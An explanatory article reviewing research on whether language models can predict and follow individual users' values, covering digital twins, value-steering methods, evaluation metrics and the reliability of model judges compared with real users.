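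In the Framing experiment, people choose between a safe and a risky option described in terms of either gains or losses. The wording shifted people's choices by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' choices by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the effect fairly well. After accounting for the wording, the correlation between people's choices and their own twins' choices was 0.003, so a person's own twin predicted their choice barely better than a random twin from the same group would have.

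The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong. A model can match the average without predicting individuals well, and vice versa.

Wang and colleagues also calculated how much human data the twins could replace. Under ideal conditions, the twins can reduce the variance of an estimate by at most the square of the correlation. With a correlation of 0.26, that is less than 7%, so even the best twins couldn't make up for recruiting 10% fewer people than planned.

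These experiments may underestimate the twins, because a person's values and personality may have little to do with how they respond to a puzzle about risk, and each participant's single answer contains some noise. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study of how negatively Americans think the opposing party views them, where party membership clearly matters. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4, two Qwen models and two Llama models. GPT-5.4 was best at identifying who departed from the average, with a correlation of 0.22, while Qwen3.8-27B was best at matching the averages, so an evaluator's choice between them would depend on which ability they wanted.

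A model can fail even more completely on topics that divide people. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) covers 133 questions from a US political survey. When asked how each respondent had voted in the 2024 presidential election, the model gave nearly the same answer for everyone. On 40 of the questions, its predictions contained no useful information about individuals.

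### Do newer models know people better?

Switching to a newer model doesn't reliably improve predictions on its own. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none exceeded the correlation of 0.232 from the best version of GPT-4.1. The six models in Zhang and Ma's study scored between 67.8% and 72.0% on the Twin-2K-500 tasks, about the same as the original 71.7%.

Park and colleagues got more encouraging results with Claude Opus 5.5. They replicated Peng and colleagues' finding for twins that had only demographics, which agreed more often with a generic simulation (75%) than with the real person (61%). Twins that had the interview and survey answers agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%).

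The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in their results to the model alone. Peng and colleagues used new questions on unfamiliar subjects, while Park and colleagues predicted survey answers partly from other answers to the same survey. In Park and colleagues' economic games, where participants had said little that was relevant, the extra information didn't help. The twins' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice and 0.21 for people's own consistency.

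Zhang and Ma's work on personality also suggests that relevance matters more than quantity. Twins that received only the information most closely related to the trait did nearly as well as twins that received everything. A few of Marta's answers about criticism and honesty might therefore be more useful than hundreds about shopping and health.

All of these studies recruited broad samples, not people with unusual values, but researchers could learn more about such people from the data than from the published averages. Peng and colleagues have released their data, and Park and colleagues offer individual scores to academic researchers. Someone could use half of the questions to sort participants by how often they give the majority answer, then calculate a skill score for each group on the other half. Using separate questions for sorting and scoring would stop a few careless answers from making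 a conventional person look both unusual and hard to predict.

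## Testing whether a model's answers move away from its default values

A model that can predict a user's survey answers may still ignore that user's values when giving advice. Suppose Oskar, a sales manager, asks a chatbot whether to apply for a promotion that an older colleague has been waiting for. Of the values at stake, Oskar cares most about power (status and control), then achievement, then benevolence towards people close to him, and least about conformity. The chatbot has his value profile but suggests that he talk to his colleague first and respect the usual order of seniority.

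To tell whether the profile had any effect, an evaluator needs to know how the chatbot would have answered without it. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) has ten models answer each question first without any instructions about values, then again at four settings, from strongly rejecting a value to strongly holding it. The comparison measures steerability, or how far a prompt or a change to the model can move its behaviour towards a stated target.

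In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran this kind of test with real people's value profiles.

### The profiles and the scenarios

The researchers grouped the survey respondents by the value each person ranked highest, then picked eight from each of the 19 groups, for a total of 152 people. Starting from the sample's average profile, they repeatedly added the person least like anyone already picked. This probably favoured unusual people, but they report results by each person's top value, not by how far each person was from average.

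Language models then wrote 1,501 scenarios, each a request for advice in which two values conflict. The two values came from different parts of Schwartz's circle, which gave 132 pairs with about a dozen scenarios each. Every scenario had two short answers, one for each value, and three validator models removed scenarios where one side was easier to defend.

In one scenario, someone has won a six-month residency to document street vendors, but they organise medicine deliveries for three elderly neighbours and feed their sister's newborn twins in the evenings. The unsteered model advised staying at home. That advice suits a user who puts caring first, so a user who strongly values achievement and independence is a better test of whether the model's answer changes. When the model knew only that user's demographics, it still recommended staying. It recommended the residency with every method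 that used the user's values.

Such dilemmas are a small part of what people ask chatbots. Poole and Jahanbakhsh searched 10,000 opening messages from real conversations and found 92 requests for personal advice, 23 of which involved a value tension. They would have missed tensions that emerged later in the conversation.

### Selecting the relevant values

Most of a person's 19 values have nothing to do with any one question. To find the ones that matter, the method calculates a score for each value:

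s = u × r

Here u is how important the value is to the user, relative to their own average, and r is how relevant it is to the question. A language model sets r to 0, 0.5 or 1. These are invented numbers for Oskar's question about the promotion:

| Value | Importance to Oskar (u) | Relevance (r) | Score (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | +1.0 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Power | +1.5 | 0.5 | +0.75 |
| Hedonism | +1.2 | 0 | 0 |
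| Benevolence | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Conformity | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The method steers towards the two values with the highest scores, which here are achievement and power. The prompt also lists up to two relevant values with negative scores as lower priorities. Taken literally, the formula could pick an irrelevant value for some users, because irrelevant values score 0, which is higher than a negative score.

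A bigger problem for unusual users is that r is the same for everyone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that one scenario may raise different values for different people. Ruth, for example, sees Ben's request for an extension as a question of fairness, while her colleagues may see only a chance to be kind. The evaluation also uses the relevance labels to decide which values to score. If the labels left out fairness, the method wouldn't steer towards it and the score wouldn't reveal the omission.

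### Three ways to steer

Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the selected values in three ways:

- Prompting names the two values, defines them and tells the model to give advice consistent with them.
- Activation steering changes the numbers inside the model as it writes, pushing them in a direction that separates answers expressing a value from answers that don't.
- Fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights for each value on pairs of answers, so that the model becomes more likely to write the kind that expresses the value.

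They compared these with three baselines. One gave the model no information about the user, one gave it the user's demographics, and one described all 19 values in words. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. Each method answered 132 scenarios for each of the 152 people, 20,064 answers in all. GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, from 1 to 6.

### Comparing an answer with a profile

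Spearman's rank correlation measures whether the answer puts the relevant values in the same order as the user does. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when they are exactly reversed. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. The chatbot's advice to Oskar puts benevolence first, then conformity, achievement and power.

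| Value | Oskar's rank | Answer's rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Achievement | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Conformity | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. The advice nearly reverses Oskar's priorities. A single result is weak evidence, though, because a random ordering of four values would score −0.8 or lower one time in six. The average over thousands of answers is much more reliable.

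Ranks don't show how much more one value matters than another. Jensen-Shannon divergence does, by comparing how the user and the answer divide their emphasis. If P is the user's distribution, Q is the answer's and M is the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

It is 0 when the distributions match and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they don't overlap at all. Suppose Oskar's emphasis on the four values, in the order of the table above, is 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

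| Answer's emphasis | Spearman's ρ | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 40%, 30% | −0.8 | 0.14 |
| 27%, 26%, 24%, 23% | 1 | 0.03 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 1 | 0 |

The second answer has a perfect rank correlation but gives the four values almost equal weight, unlike Oskar. Some researchers report the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which would be 0.37 for the first answer. An evaluator shouldn't compare one study's distances with another's divergences.

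### How far the answers moved

| What the model received | Spearman's ρ | JS divergence | Judged logic, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 0.176 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 0.172 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile | 0.292 | 0.152 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.372 | 0.141 | 3.81 |
| The same prompt plus activation steering | 0.478 | 0.133 | 3.16 |
| The same prompt plus fine-tuning | 0.522 | 0.126 | 3.41 |

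Knowing someone's demographics made almost no difference. The full profile helped, but the selected values helped more, even though they contain less information. Fine-tuning without the prompt scored only 0.377, so combining fine-tuning with the prompt worked much better than using either alone.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh credit the improvement over the full profile to query-specific selection and to contrasting high priorities with low ones. The contrast may account for most of the improvement. In a smaller comparison, removing the list of lower priorities from the prompt reduced the score from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as the full profile's 0.292.

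Other studies also suggest that irrelevant information makes models perform worse. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six reward models and general chatbots could choose the answer that a described user would prefer. The full user descriptions combined about 200 value statements with four style preferences. The best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time with the full description, but over 99% of the time with only the relevant facts. The second figure is high partly because the test includes only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly when given those facts.

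Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* that, in models without instruction tuning, adding a trait to a full profile changed the answers only 2–10% as much as stating the trait alone.

Ghate and colleagues also had models choose between an answer that matched the user's values in the wrong style and one that had the right style but fitted the values less well. Without instructions about which mattered more, the models favoured style by about 33 percentage points. A model with that tendency might give Marta a short, blunt message that tells her to have a quiet word with her coworker.

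Poole and Jahanbakhsh found the same pattern on two other models. On Qwen3-8B, the correlation rose from 0.096 by default to 0.541 when the prompt included the selected values, and to 0.593 when the model was also fine-tuned. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which they could steer only by prompting, it rose from 0.064 to 0.354. All three models are small or inexpensive, and stronger ones may follow such prompts better.

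It is also unclear how good a score of 0.522 is. The profiles and the ratings both contain errors, so even ideal advice would score below 1. Having skilled human advisers write answers for some of the profiles would give a more realistic upper benchmark.

### Were self-enhancement values harder to reach?

Users who put power or achievement first ended up with some of the lowest correlations. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that the models' defaults are prosocial, meaning they favour helping and getting along with others, and that steering against those defaults is harder. Their results for Qwen and Gemini support the claim about prosocial defaults better than the claim about steering. The table shows each model's correlation by default and with the best method tested on it.

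| User's top value | Qwen, default | Qwen, best | Gain | Gemini, default | Gemini, best | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over people | −0.04 | 0.52 | 0.56 | −0.08 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Power over resources | −0.05 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Achievement | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Caring | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Scores for users who put power over people first started below zero, so the default advice tended to reverse their priorities. Their scores then rose more than those of users who put caring first, but finished lower because they had started lower. Users who put achievement first fit the claim better, since they gained the least on both models. But their default scores were close to the overall average on Qwen (0.08 against 0.096) and above it on Gemini (0.13 against 0.064), so their small gains can't be explained by default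 advice that was unusually opposed to their values.

Studies using other measures found similar results. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) found that prompting raised a model's normalised score by 0.37 for achievement and 0.22 for power, compared with 0.19 for benevolence. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) found that older models were easier to steer towards opinions they already chose by default in a survey only 51.5% of the time, hardly better than chance.

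The measurement could also be responsible, because GPT-4o-mini may detect care for others in advice more readily than ambition. The correlation also covers every relevant value, so an answer could express Oskar's ambition perfectly and still lose points for putting conformity above benevolence. Having people rate the advice given to users who put achievement first would help show whether the steering or the scoring failed.

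### What human readers noticed

Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to rate how strongly answers expressed particular values, on the same scale from 1 to 6. Each person read five default answers and five that the model gave when prompted to express selected values. Ratings of the targeted values rose from 4.44 to 4.62, a difference of 0.19 before rounding. Ratings of other values hardly changed, so the prompt affected the intended values, but only slightly.

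That seems modest beside a correlation that nearly tripled, from 0.131 to 0.372, but small changes can reorder values with similar scores. If an answer scores 4.0 for conformity and 3.9 for power, raising power by 0.19 puts power ahead. The correlation can therefore improve a lot while the advice reads much as it did before.

The automatic ratings correlated at 0.48 with the human ones, a moderate correlation between two noisy sets of ratings. That is enough to compare averages over thousands of answers, but not to judge whether one particular answer reflects Oskar's values. Participants never rated the values expressed in the best method's answers, so its score of 0.522 depends entirely on the automatic rater.

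### Did steering damage the reasoning?

GPT-4o scored how well each answer's reasons supported its recommendation. The average score fell from 4.00 by default to 3.41 with the prompt and fine-tuning, and to 3.16 with the prompt and activation steering. This could mean that the steered models reasoned less well, or that GPT-4o gave answers lower scores because of what they recommended.

The judge had instructions not to reward advice for being kind, cautious or conventional. Answers steered by prompt towards personal values such as achievement still averaged 3.68, compared with 3.86 for social values such as caring. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think the judge was partly penalising the values themselves. But the models may also be worse at arguing for ambition than for kindness.

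Human ratings give some support to the first explanation. Fifty-two people used the same instructions to rate a sample of the answers.

| Method | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.10 | 3.97 |
| Prompt with selected values | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The same prompt plus fine-tuning | 3.88 | 3.41 |

From the first row to the last, the average human score fell by 0.22 points and GPT-4o's by 0.56, so people also saw a decline, but less than half as large. An evaluator who trusted only GPT-4o might reject a method that serves unusual users reasonably well, but one who dismissed its scores as bias would miss a real decline.

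The steering techniques cause some of that loss in quality. In an early version, Poole and Jahanbakhsh fine-tuned the model on short examples and got answers too brief to deal with the dilemma, so they switched to longer examples. In a bachelor's thesis on activation steering, *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, Diaconescu (2026) found that text quality collapsed when the steering was too strong. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, rose from 7.7 to 48,581 as the answers turned into repetitive strings.

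The value-tension scenarios could directly test whether the judge, GPT-4o, is biased against ambitious answers. Each scenario already has two short answers that favour different values. People could pick out the pairs in which both answers are argued equally well. If GPT-4o still scored the ambitious answer lower in those pairs, the difference would have to come from the judge.

### Demographic labels as a substitute for values

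Reward models also respond weakly to demographic descriptions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested open reward models on questions from US opinion surveys and measured how closely the answers they favoured matched those of different groups. It then added a description of a group to the prompt as a short biography, an instruction to answer like a member of the group, or a question and answer about the person's background. The effect sizes were between 0.064 and 0.148, where 0 means no effect, and most models matched the group better without the description.

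Elle collected most of the data in 2024, and some of the models were very small. The reward models that Ghate and colleagues tested did respond when given people's actual values and preferences, and the best one's accuracy rose from 42% with no information to about 75%. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a model that ignores a label such as "woman, aged 45" might still use a statement of the woman's values.

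A label can even cancel the effect of a stated view. Liu and colleagues tested "incongruous" personas, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Models were asked to write statements the persona would agree with, and GPT-4 checked which side each statement supported. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but its design is still useful.

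On political topics, the models took the correct side 91.6% of the time when they received only the opinion. Adding a political label that usually goes with the opinion made little difference (92.5%), but adding the opposite label reduced the figure to 75.9%. The models sometimes wrote what a typical liberal would think, even though the prompt gave a different opinion. Such combinations are common, since 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. Testing a current model with and without the label would show whether it still makes this mistake.

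### When movement isn't faithful

A model's answers can move far from its default and still not match the user. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) took 2,120 sentences from Reddit discussions of autism and asked language models to rewrite each one twice. One version was meant to sound like an autistic person addressing other autistic people, and the other like a non-autistic person addressing other non-autistic people. The prompts were otherwise identical. After excluding unusable output, they had 13,274 pairs from seven models.

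The two versions had an average similarity of 0.66, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Rizvi and colleagues conclude that most models produced nearly the same text for both. That overstates the result, because two faithful rewrites of one sentence ought to mean roughly the same thing. Their examples of how the models failed are more convincing:

- Mistral NeMo often returned a heading with nothing under it for the autistic version, but wrote a coherent paraphrase for the other.
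- Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 described the task instead of doing it.
- Dolphin Mistral wrote two clearly different versions, but it invented their content from stereotypes about each audience.

An evaluator who measured only the distance between each model's two answers would rate Dolphin Mistral the most steerable. Rizvi and colleagues blame safety training for these failures, but seven small models are too few to separate the effects of training from other differences. The prompts also told the models to save their work as a spreadsheet, which may explain some of their comments about the task. Because "autistic" describes a large and varied group, the test can't show whether a model could learn how one autistic person writes.

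Zhou and colleagues compared responsiveness with accuracy more directly by testing open models, before and after instruction training, against the answers of different groups in US surveys. In six of eight comparisons, the version whose answers changed more with the described person matched the real answers less well. Responsiveness may not have caused the errors, because the more responsive version was always the instruction-trained one, and correcting the models' overconfidence removed most of the disadvantage.

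The correction couldn't fix answers that moved in the wrong direction. When two groups of people differed on a question, the models got the direction of the difference right only 57–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two random halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95% of the time.

### Training on one user's preferences

A model can also learn directly from a user's choices between answers, without anyone having to name the user's values first. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of learning or predicting preferences on three datasets. The methods' performance differed by up to 36% where users strongly disagreed with each other, but nearly all the methods performed about the same on summaries of Reddit posts, where people mostly agreed.

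Users were counted as a minority if a majority vote matched their choices less than 50% of the time. Disagreement alone doesn't produce such users. In one dataset, people disagreed about nearly every pair of answers, yet the majority matched each of them 51–59% of the time. Another dataset, based on the PersonalLLM benchmark, had a user whom the majority matched only 33% of the time. Always choosing the answer the majority rejected would have matched that user about twice as often.

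A reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices did not preserve this user's preferences, but a separate model trained only on the user's own choices did. The method with the best average accuracy, which learned from everyone's choices while tracking who made each one, only partly preserved them. An evaluator who chose a method by average accuracy would therefore have chosen the wrong one for the user who most needed personalisation.

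The minority user was simulated by a reward model, so its choices were perfectly consistent. A real user would be less consistent and would rarely supply thousands of choices. Dong and colleagues also tested new users with only 30 to 300 choices each. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user worked barely better than using the pooled model. A method designed to learn from few examples came close to the accuracy of individual models trained on far more data.

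Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was already good at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Training on the two datasets with simulated preferences made it better at predicting those preferences but up to 20% worse on tests of safety and reasoning. Training on the Reddit summaries barely changed its performance.

These tests measured which answers the reward model scored higher, not whether a chatbot trained with it would behave dangerously. The losses also may not come from anything harmful in the users' preferences, because further training on a narrow set of examples can weaken a model's existing skills. An evaluator can check for this by training a second copy on the same number of choices pooled from many users. If both copies get worse by the same amount, the extra training is the likely cause. If only the personalised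 copy gets worse, the evaluator should look at what it learned from that user's choices.

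## Who judges the answers: the user, other people or a model

Suppose a chatbot drafts two replies to Marta, who wants to point out a wrong figure on her coworker's slide. One gives her a sentence to say in the meeting, and the other suggests talking to the coworker privately afterwards. Marta can choose the reply that suits her better, which gives a first-person rating. A stranger can read a description of her and choose on her behalf. Or an evaluator can give the description to a language model, which acts as a personalised judge.

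Individual alignment concerns what Marta intends or values, so her own rating is the most direct evidence, but also the slowest and most expensive to collect. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from a 2025 conference on language technology. Seventeen used language models as judges, and only ten of those checked whether the judge was reliable. Two of the 31 ran studies with real end users.

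### When the description runs out

No description of a user covers everything. If Marta is described only as an engineer in her thirties who values honesty, a judge can't tell whether she would correct a coworker in front of others. A judge who has to choose anyway may go by what most engineers would want and pick the private correction. Like filling gaps with a group average, this would be right for most people but wrong for someone like Marta, whose values differ from the group's.

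The main studies of personalised judges haven't properly tested this hypothesis, though some of their results fit it. A proper test would require recruiting users with unusual values and comparing judges' errors on those users' conflict cases with errors on their ordinary ones.

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested whether four models could predict a person's choice between two answers from a description of that person. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4 had the highest average accuracy.

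| Dataset | What the judge had to predict | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which answer fits the author of a post | 94.6% |
| PRISM | Which chatbot answer a person rated higher | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | A person's answer in a US opinion survey | 63.5% |
| Empathetic Conversation | A person's response to a news article, usually a distressing one | 59.1% |

The Reddit items are easy because one of the answers plainly matches the description, so they test reading more than knowledge of the person. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and the other scores are mainly of historical interest. But the problem that Dong and colleagues identified also applies to other models. You can't tell much about what someone likes to drink from knowing that they are a doctor, and a better model can't extract information that isn't there.

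They also cut each description down to the single feature ranked least important. On PRISM, GPT-4 was right 72.7% of the time, the same as with the full description. Knowing the person seems to have contributed almost nothing to its accuracy there, which probably came from recognising which answer most people would like. On OpinionQA, where neither answer is better written, the same cut lowered its accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, from 63.4% to 58.8%.

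Human strangers predicted people's answers about as well as GPT-4 did. For 300 of the OpinionQA items, three strangers read each description of a person and voted on what that person had answered. The majority vote was right 190 times, compared with 187 for GPT-4.

### What happens to the cases a judge is unsure of

One remedy is to have the judge flag judgements it is unsure of. Dong and colleagues asked the models to rate their certainty from 1 to 100 and counted ratings of 80 or above as confident. GPT-4's accuracy on its confident judgements rose to about 90% on PRISM and 80% on OpinionQA.

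Keeping only the answers a model was confident about excluded most of the data. GPT-4 was confident about 12% of the PRISM items, 16% of the OpinionQA items and 4 of the 506 items on empathy. Another model, Command R+, was confident about only two of 3,015 OpinionQA items and got both right.

Dong and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 did better than human strangers on confident judgements, scoring 79% against 71%. These percentages come from only 48 and 42 items, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

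The discarded cases may come disproportionately from unusual users. When GPT-4 was given only the least important feature of each person on PRISM, it was confident about 92 items and got 88% of them right. With so little information about each person, it was more likely confident because one answer looked better for almost anyone. A filter that favours such items keeps the questions on which users agree.

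Some invented numbers show how this could mislead an evaluator. Suppose a judge makes 1,000 judgements, 200 of them on conflict cases.

| | All judgements | Confident judgements | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| User agrees with the majority | 800 | 120 | 114 |
| Conflict cases | 200 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 130 | 118 |

Filtering reduces conflict cases from 20% of the test to 8%, and the judge gets most of the remaining ones wrong, yet its overall score of 91% makes it look reliable. Dong and colleagues didn't report whose items the filter removed, so nobody knows whether this happened in their data. An evaluator using such a filter should count how many conflict cases remain and send the uncertain ones to the user instead of dropping them.

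### Judges who agree with each other

Researchers often defend a model judge by showing that it agrees with human annotators. For *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science graduate students read user profiles and chose the more personalised and useful of two answers. The model judge matched their majority choice 90% of the time. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), agreement between a model judge and two annotators who followed identical guidelines was 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

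These figures are high, but the annotators weren't the users. If a stranger and a model read Marta's description and both choose the private word, they are wrong even though they agree.

Agreement between judges is more informative when they have the user's own criteria. Ma and colleagues gave people and a model rubrics listing what each user needed from an answer, and the two favoured the same answer in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. Applying a good rubric seems fairly easy, but it is harder to obtain one that includes whatever makes the user unusual.

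*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. One model plays the user and knows the full need behind each request, while a separate model judges the result from outside the conversation, without that information. Two human annotators, who were also outsiders, agreed more with the outside judge than with the simulated user. Yet the simulated user's ratings were better at separating the agent's successes from its failures, so choosing a judge by its agreement with people would have meant choosing the less accurate one. A simulated user's ratings can't establish how real users would rate the results, but they isolate the effect of missing information.

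A judge can also respond strongly to a description and still be wrong about the person. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, had models compare answers to coding problems on behalf of four programmers described to them. With identical prompts, the judges preferred one model's answers 3% of the time for a beginner and 91% of the time for an advanced programmer. But a beginner who likes terse, expert-level code would get the verdict that suits a typical beginner.

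### Judges compared with real users

The clearest evidence that judges miss what users care about comes from MyScholarQA, a tool by Balepur and colleagues that searches scientific papers and writes reports tailored to each researcher. It infers a profile of the user from papers they select, suggests actions such as adding a section on metrics, and then writes the report.

Personalised actions did well in the first tests, which followed the usual practice of using simulated users and automatic measures. A model judge given the simulated user's profile chose them over generic actions 91–95% of the time, depending on which model had written them. In an early trial, five real users liked both kinds about equally.

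Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each. Participants brought five papers and three questions of their own, rated the tool's output, and were satisfied with 73% of it. Their complaints about the rest included nine common faults that the automatic measures had missed.

| Part of the output | Fault | Share of complaints about that part |
|---|---|---|
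| Profile | Wrong terms or details for the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Something true of a few papers presented as true of the user | 17.9% |
| Profile | A general habit of the field presented as the user's own | 12.8% |
| Profile | A false contrast ("You are X, not Y") | 12.2% |
| Actions | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| Actions | Off the topic of the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
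| Report | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignored part of the chosen action | 22.8% |

In one small, measured case of filling a gap with convention, a model writing user profiles presented a habit of the field as the user's own. One profile noted that the user lists their contributions, which most computer scientists do in their papers. A model acting as a judge might not make the same mistake.

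Balepur and colleagues tested whether four models could judge outputs for these faults when given the material that users had seen, a definition of each fault and six examples. For every output that a user had disliked, the test included two that the same user had liked, so a judge that always predicted "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that.

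The test could have missed a slight ability in a judge. Only about 280 of the participants' 1,044 ratings were complaints, and these were divided among many faults. Balepur and colleagues also used a strict threshold for significance because they made many comparisons. Still, a judge good enough to replace users should have passed. The participants were all computer scientists who already used similar tools, and their complaints mostly concerned research needs, so the study doesn't show whether judges do even worse on unusual values.

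Some researchers replace the description with a record of the person's past choices. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a method that shows a model one person's past judgements, the person's reasons for them, and data on how the person used the rating interface. The model first predicts whether the person would prefer either of two new answers, and then which one. This should suit unusual users better than a description does, because their past choices can contradict the stereotype.

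Such a judge needs checking against the same person's real ratings. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) proposes measuring the judge's average error on individual ratings and comparing how the judge and the users rank competing systems. An evaluator interested in unusual users needs the first check. If 90 of 100 users prefer system A and the judge predicts that all of them do, its ranking matches the users' overall ranking, but it is wrong about the ten who prefer system B.

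### Rewarding the appearance of personalisation

Zhang and colleagues studied how models extract facts about users from their chats and use them. To test how well models use these facts, they gave five models a request and the user attributes that people had judged relevant to it, and asked for a personalised answer. Three raters compared each personalised answer with a generic one on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no preference.

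The raters judged 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. Answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged slightly above 3, and those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 averaged below 3.

As judges, the same five models all gave higher scores than the people did. The best judge's scores correlated at about 0.37 with the human ratings, well below the 0.77 or so that the standard formula gives for a judge that perfectly captured the raters' shared opinion, when compared with the average of all three raters. The raters correlated at only 0.325 with each other, but averaging their ratings cancels out some of the disagreement. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the human ratings reached only about 0.3.

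When used as judges, several open-weight models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned an attribute of the user, for example by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions changed the human raters' scores by only 0.03 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite bias and scored these answers 0.39 points lower.

Models that mentioned attributes more often in their own answers also rewarded them more as judges. The correlation was 0.90, but this is a rough estimate from only five models. An evaluator would be wise not to let a model judge its own answers. Otherwise, a reply to Marta that began "Since you value candour" but then recommended a private word might score higher than one that told her what to say in the meeting.

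The three raters had never met the people whose chats supplied the attributes, so the 54.6% is an outside judgement. The users might have liked more or fewer of the answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge. Researchers can measure how much users and outsiders differ by collecting ratings from both. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), people rated conversations they had taken part in, and three outsiders then answered the same questions.

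### Noticing that an answer ignores the user

Strangers are much better at one part of judging, noticing when an answer has ignored something the user said. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) uses 403 artificial conversation histories, each ending in a request. Each request has one good answer and one with a planted error. The flawed answer either neglects information that applies (under-personalised), uses information that doesn't (over-personalised) or misapplies information, for instance by following an online-only requirement after the user has switched to a hybrid arrangement.

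Two people and several models read the history and judged each answer separately. The table shows how often they recognised each kind of error in 100 of the scenarios, and how often they found fault with a good answer.

| Judge | Under-personalised | Over-personalised | Misapplied | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two people | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
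| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |

People recognised 34 of the 36 under-personalised answers, and the best model recognised 23. Kimi recognised more of the over-personalised answers than people did, but it also marked about a quarter of the good answers as faulty. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 but left its individual results out of the public version, so the best published score, 63.9%, may not be the best score a model achieved.

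The models often noticed that something was wrong with an answer but named the opposite problem. Across all 403 scenarios, they labelled 26.6% of the under-personalised answers as over-personalised. A developer who trusted those labels would make the chatbot use less of what it knew about the user, when it should be using more. Someone like Marta would then get even more conventional advice.

Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly. The models' main difficulty was in judging how much that information should count. They chose the good answer 89% of the time when it was shown beside the bad one, but when they scored each answer separately, they rated the good one higher in only 63% of pairs. Evaluators who have to use a model judge should therefore show it pairs, though a choice between two answers doesn't identify what is wrong with the worse one.

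Gap-filling doesn't explain these errors, because the histories contained the necessary information. A fuller description of the user won't fix a judge that misreads the one it has. The conversations were artificial, though, and Liu and colleagues decided in advance what each answer should have done. The two people who judged the answers also judged how much influence each piece of information should have. After they settled their differences, their verdicts matched the benchmark's 86.3% of the time, so the benchmark's verdicts are open to some dispute.

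### Where people's tastes divide

Judges that rely on a shared idea of a good answer should struggle most when people disagree about what is good. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. It compared these with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. The scores tracked people's average ratings less closely when the answers were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed.

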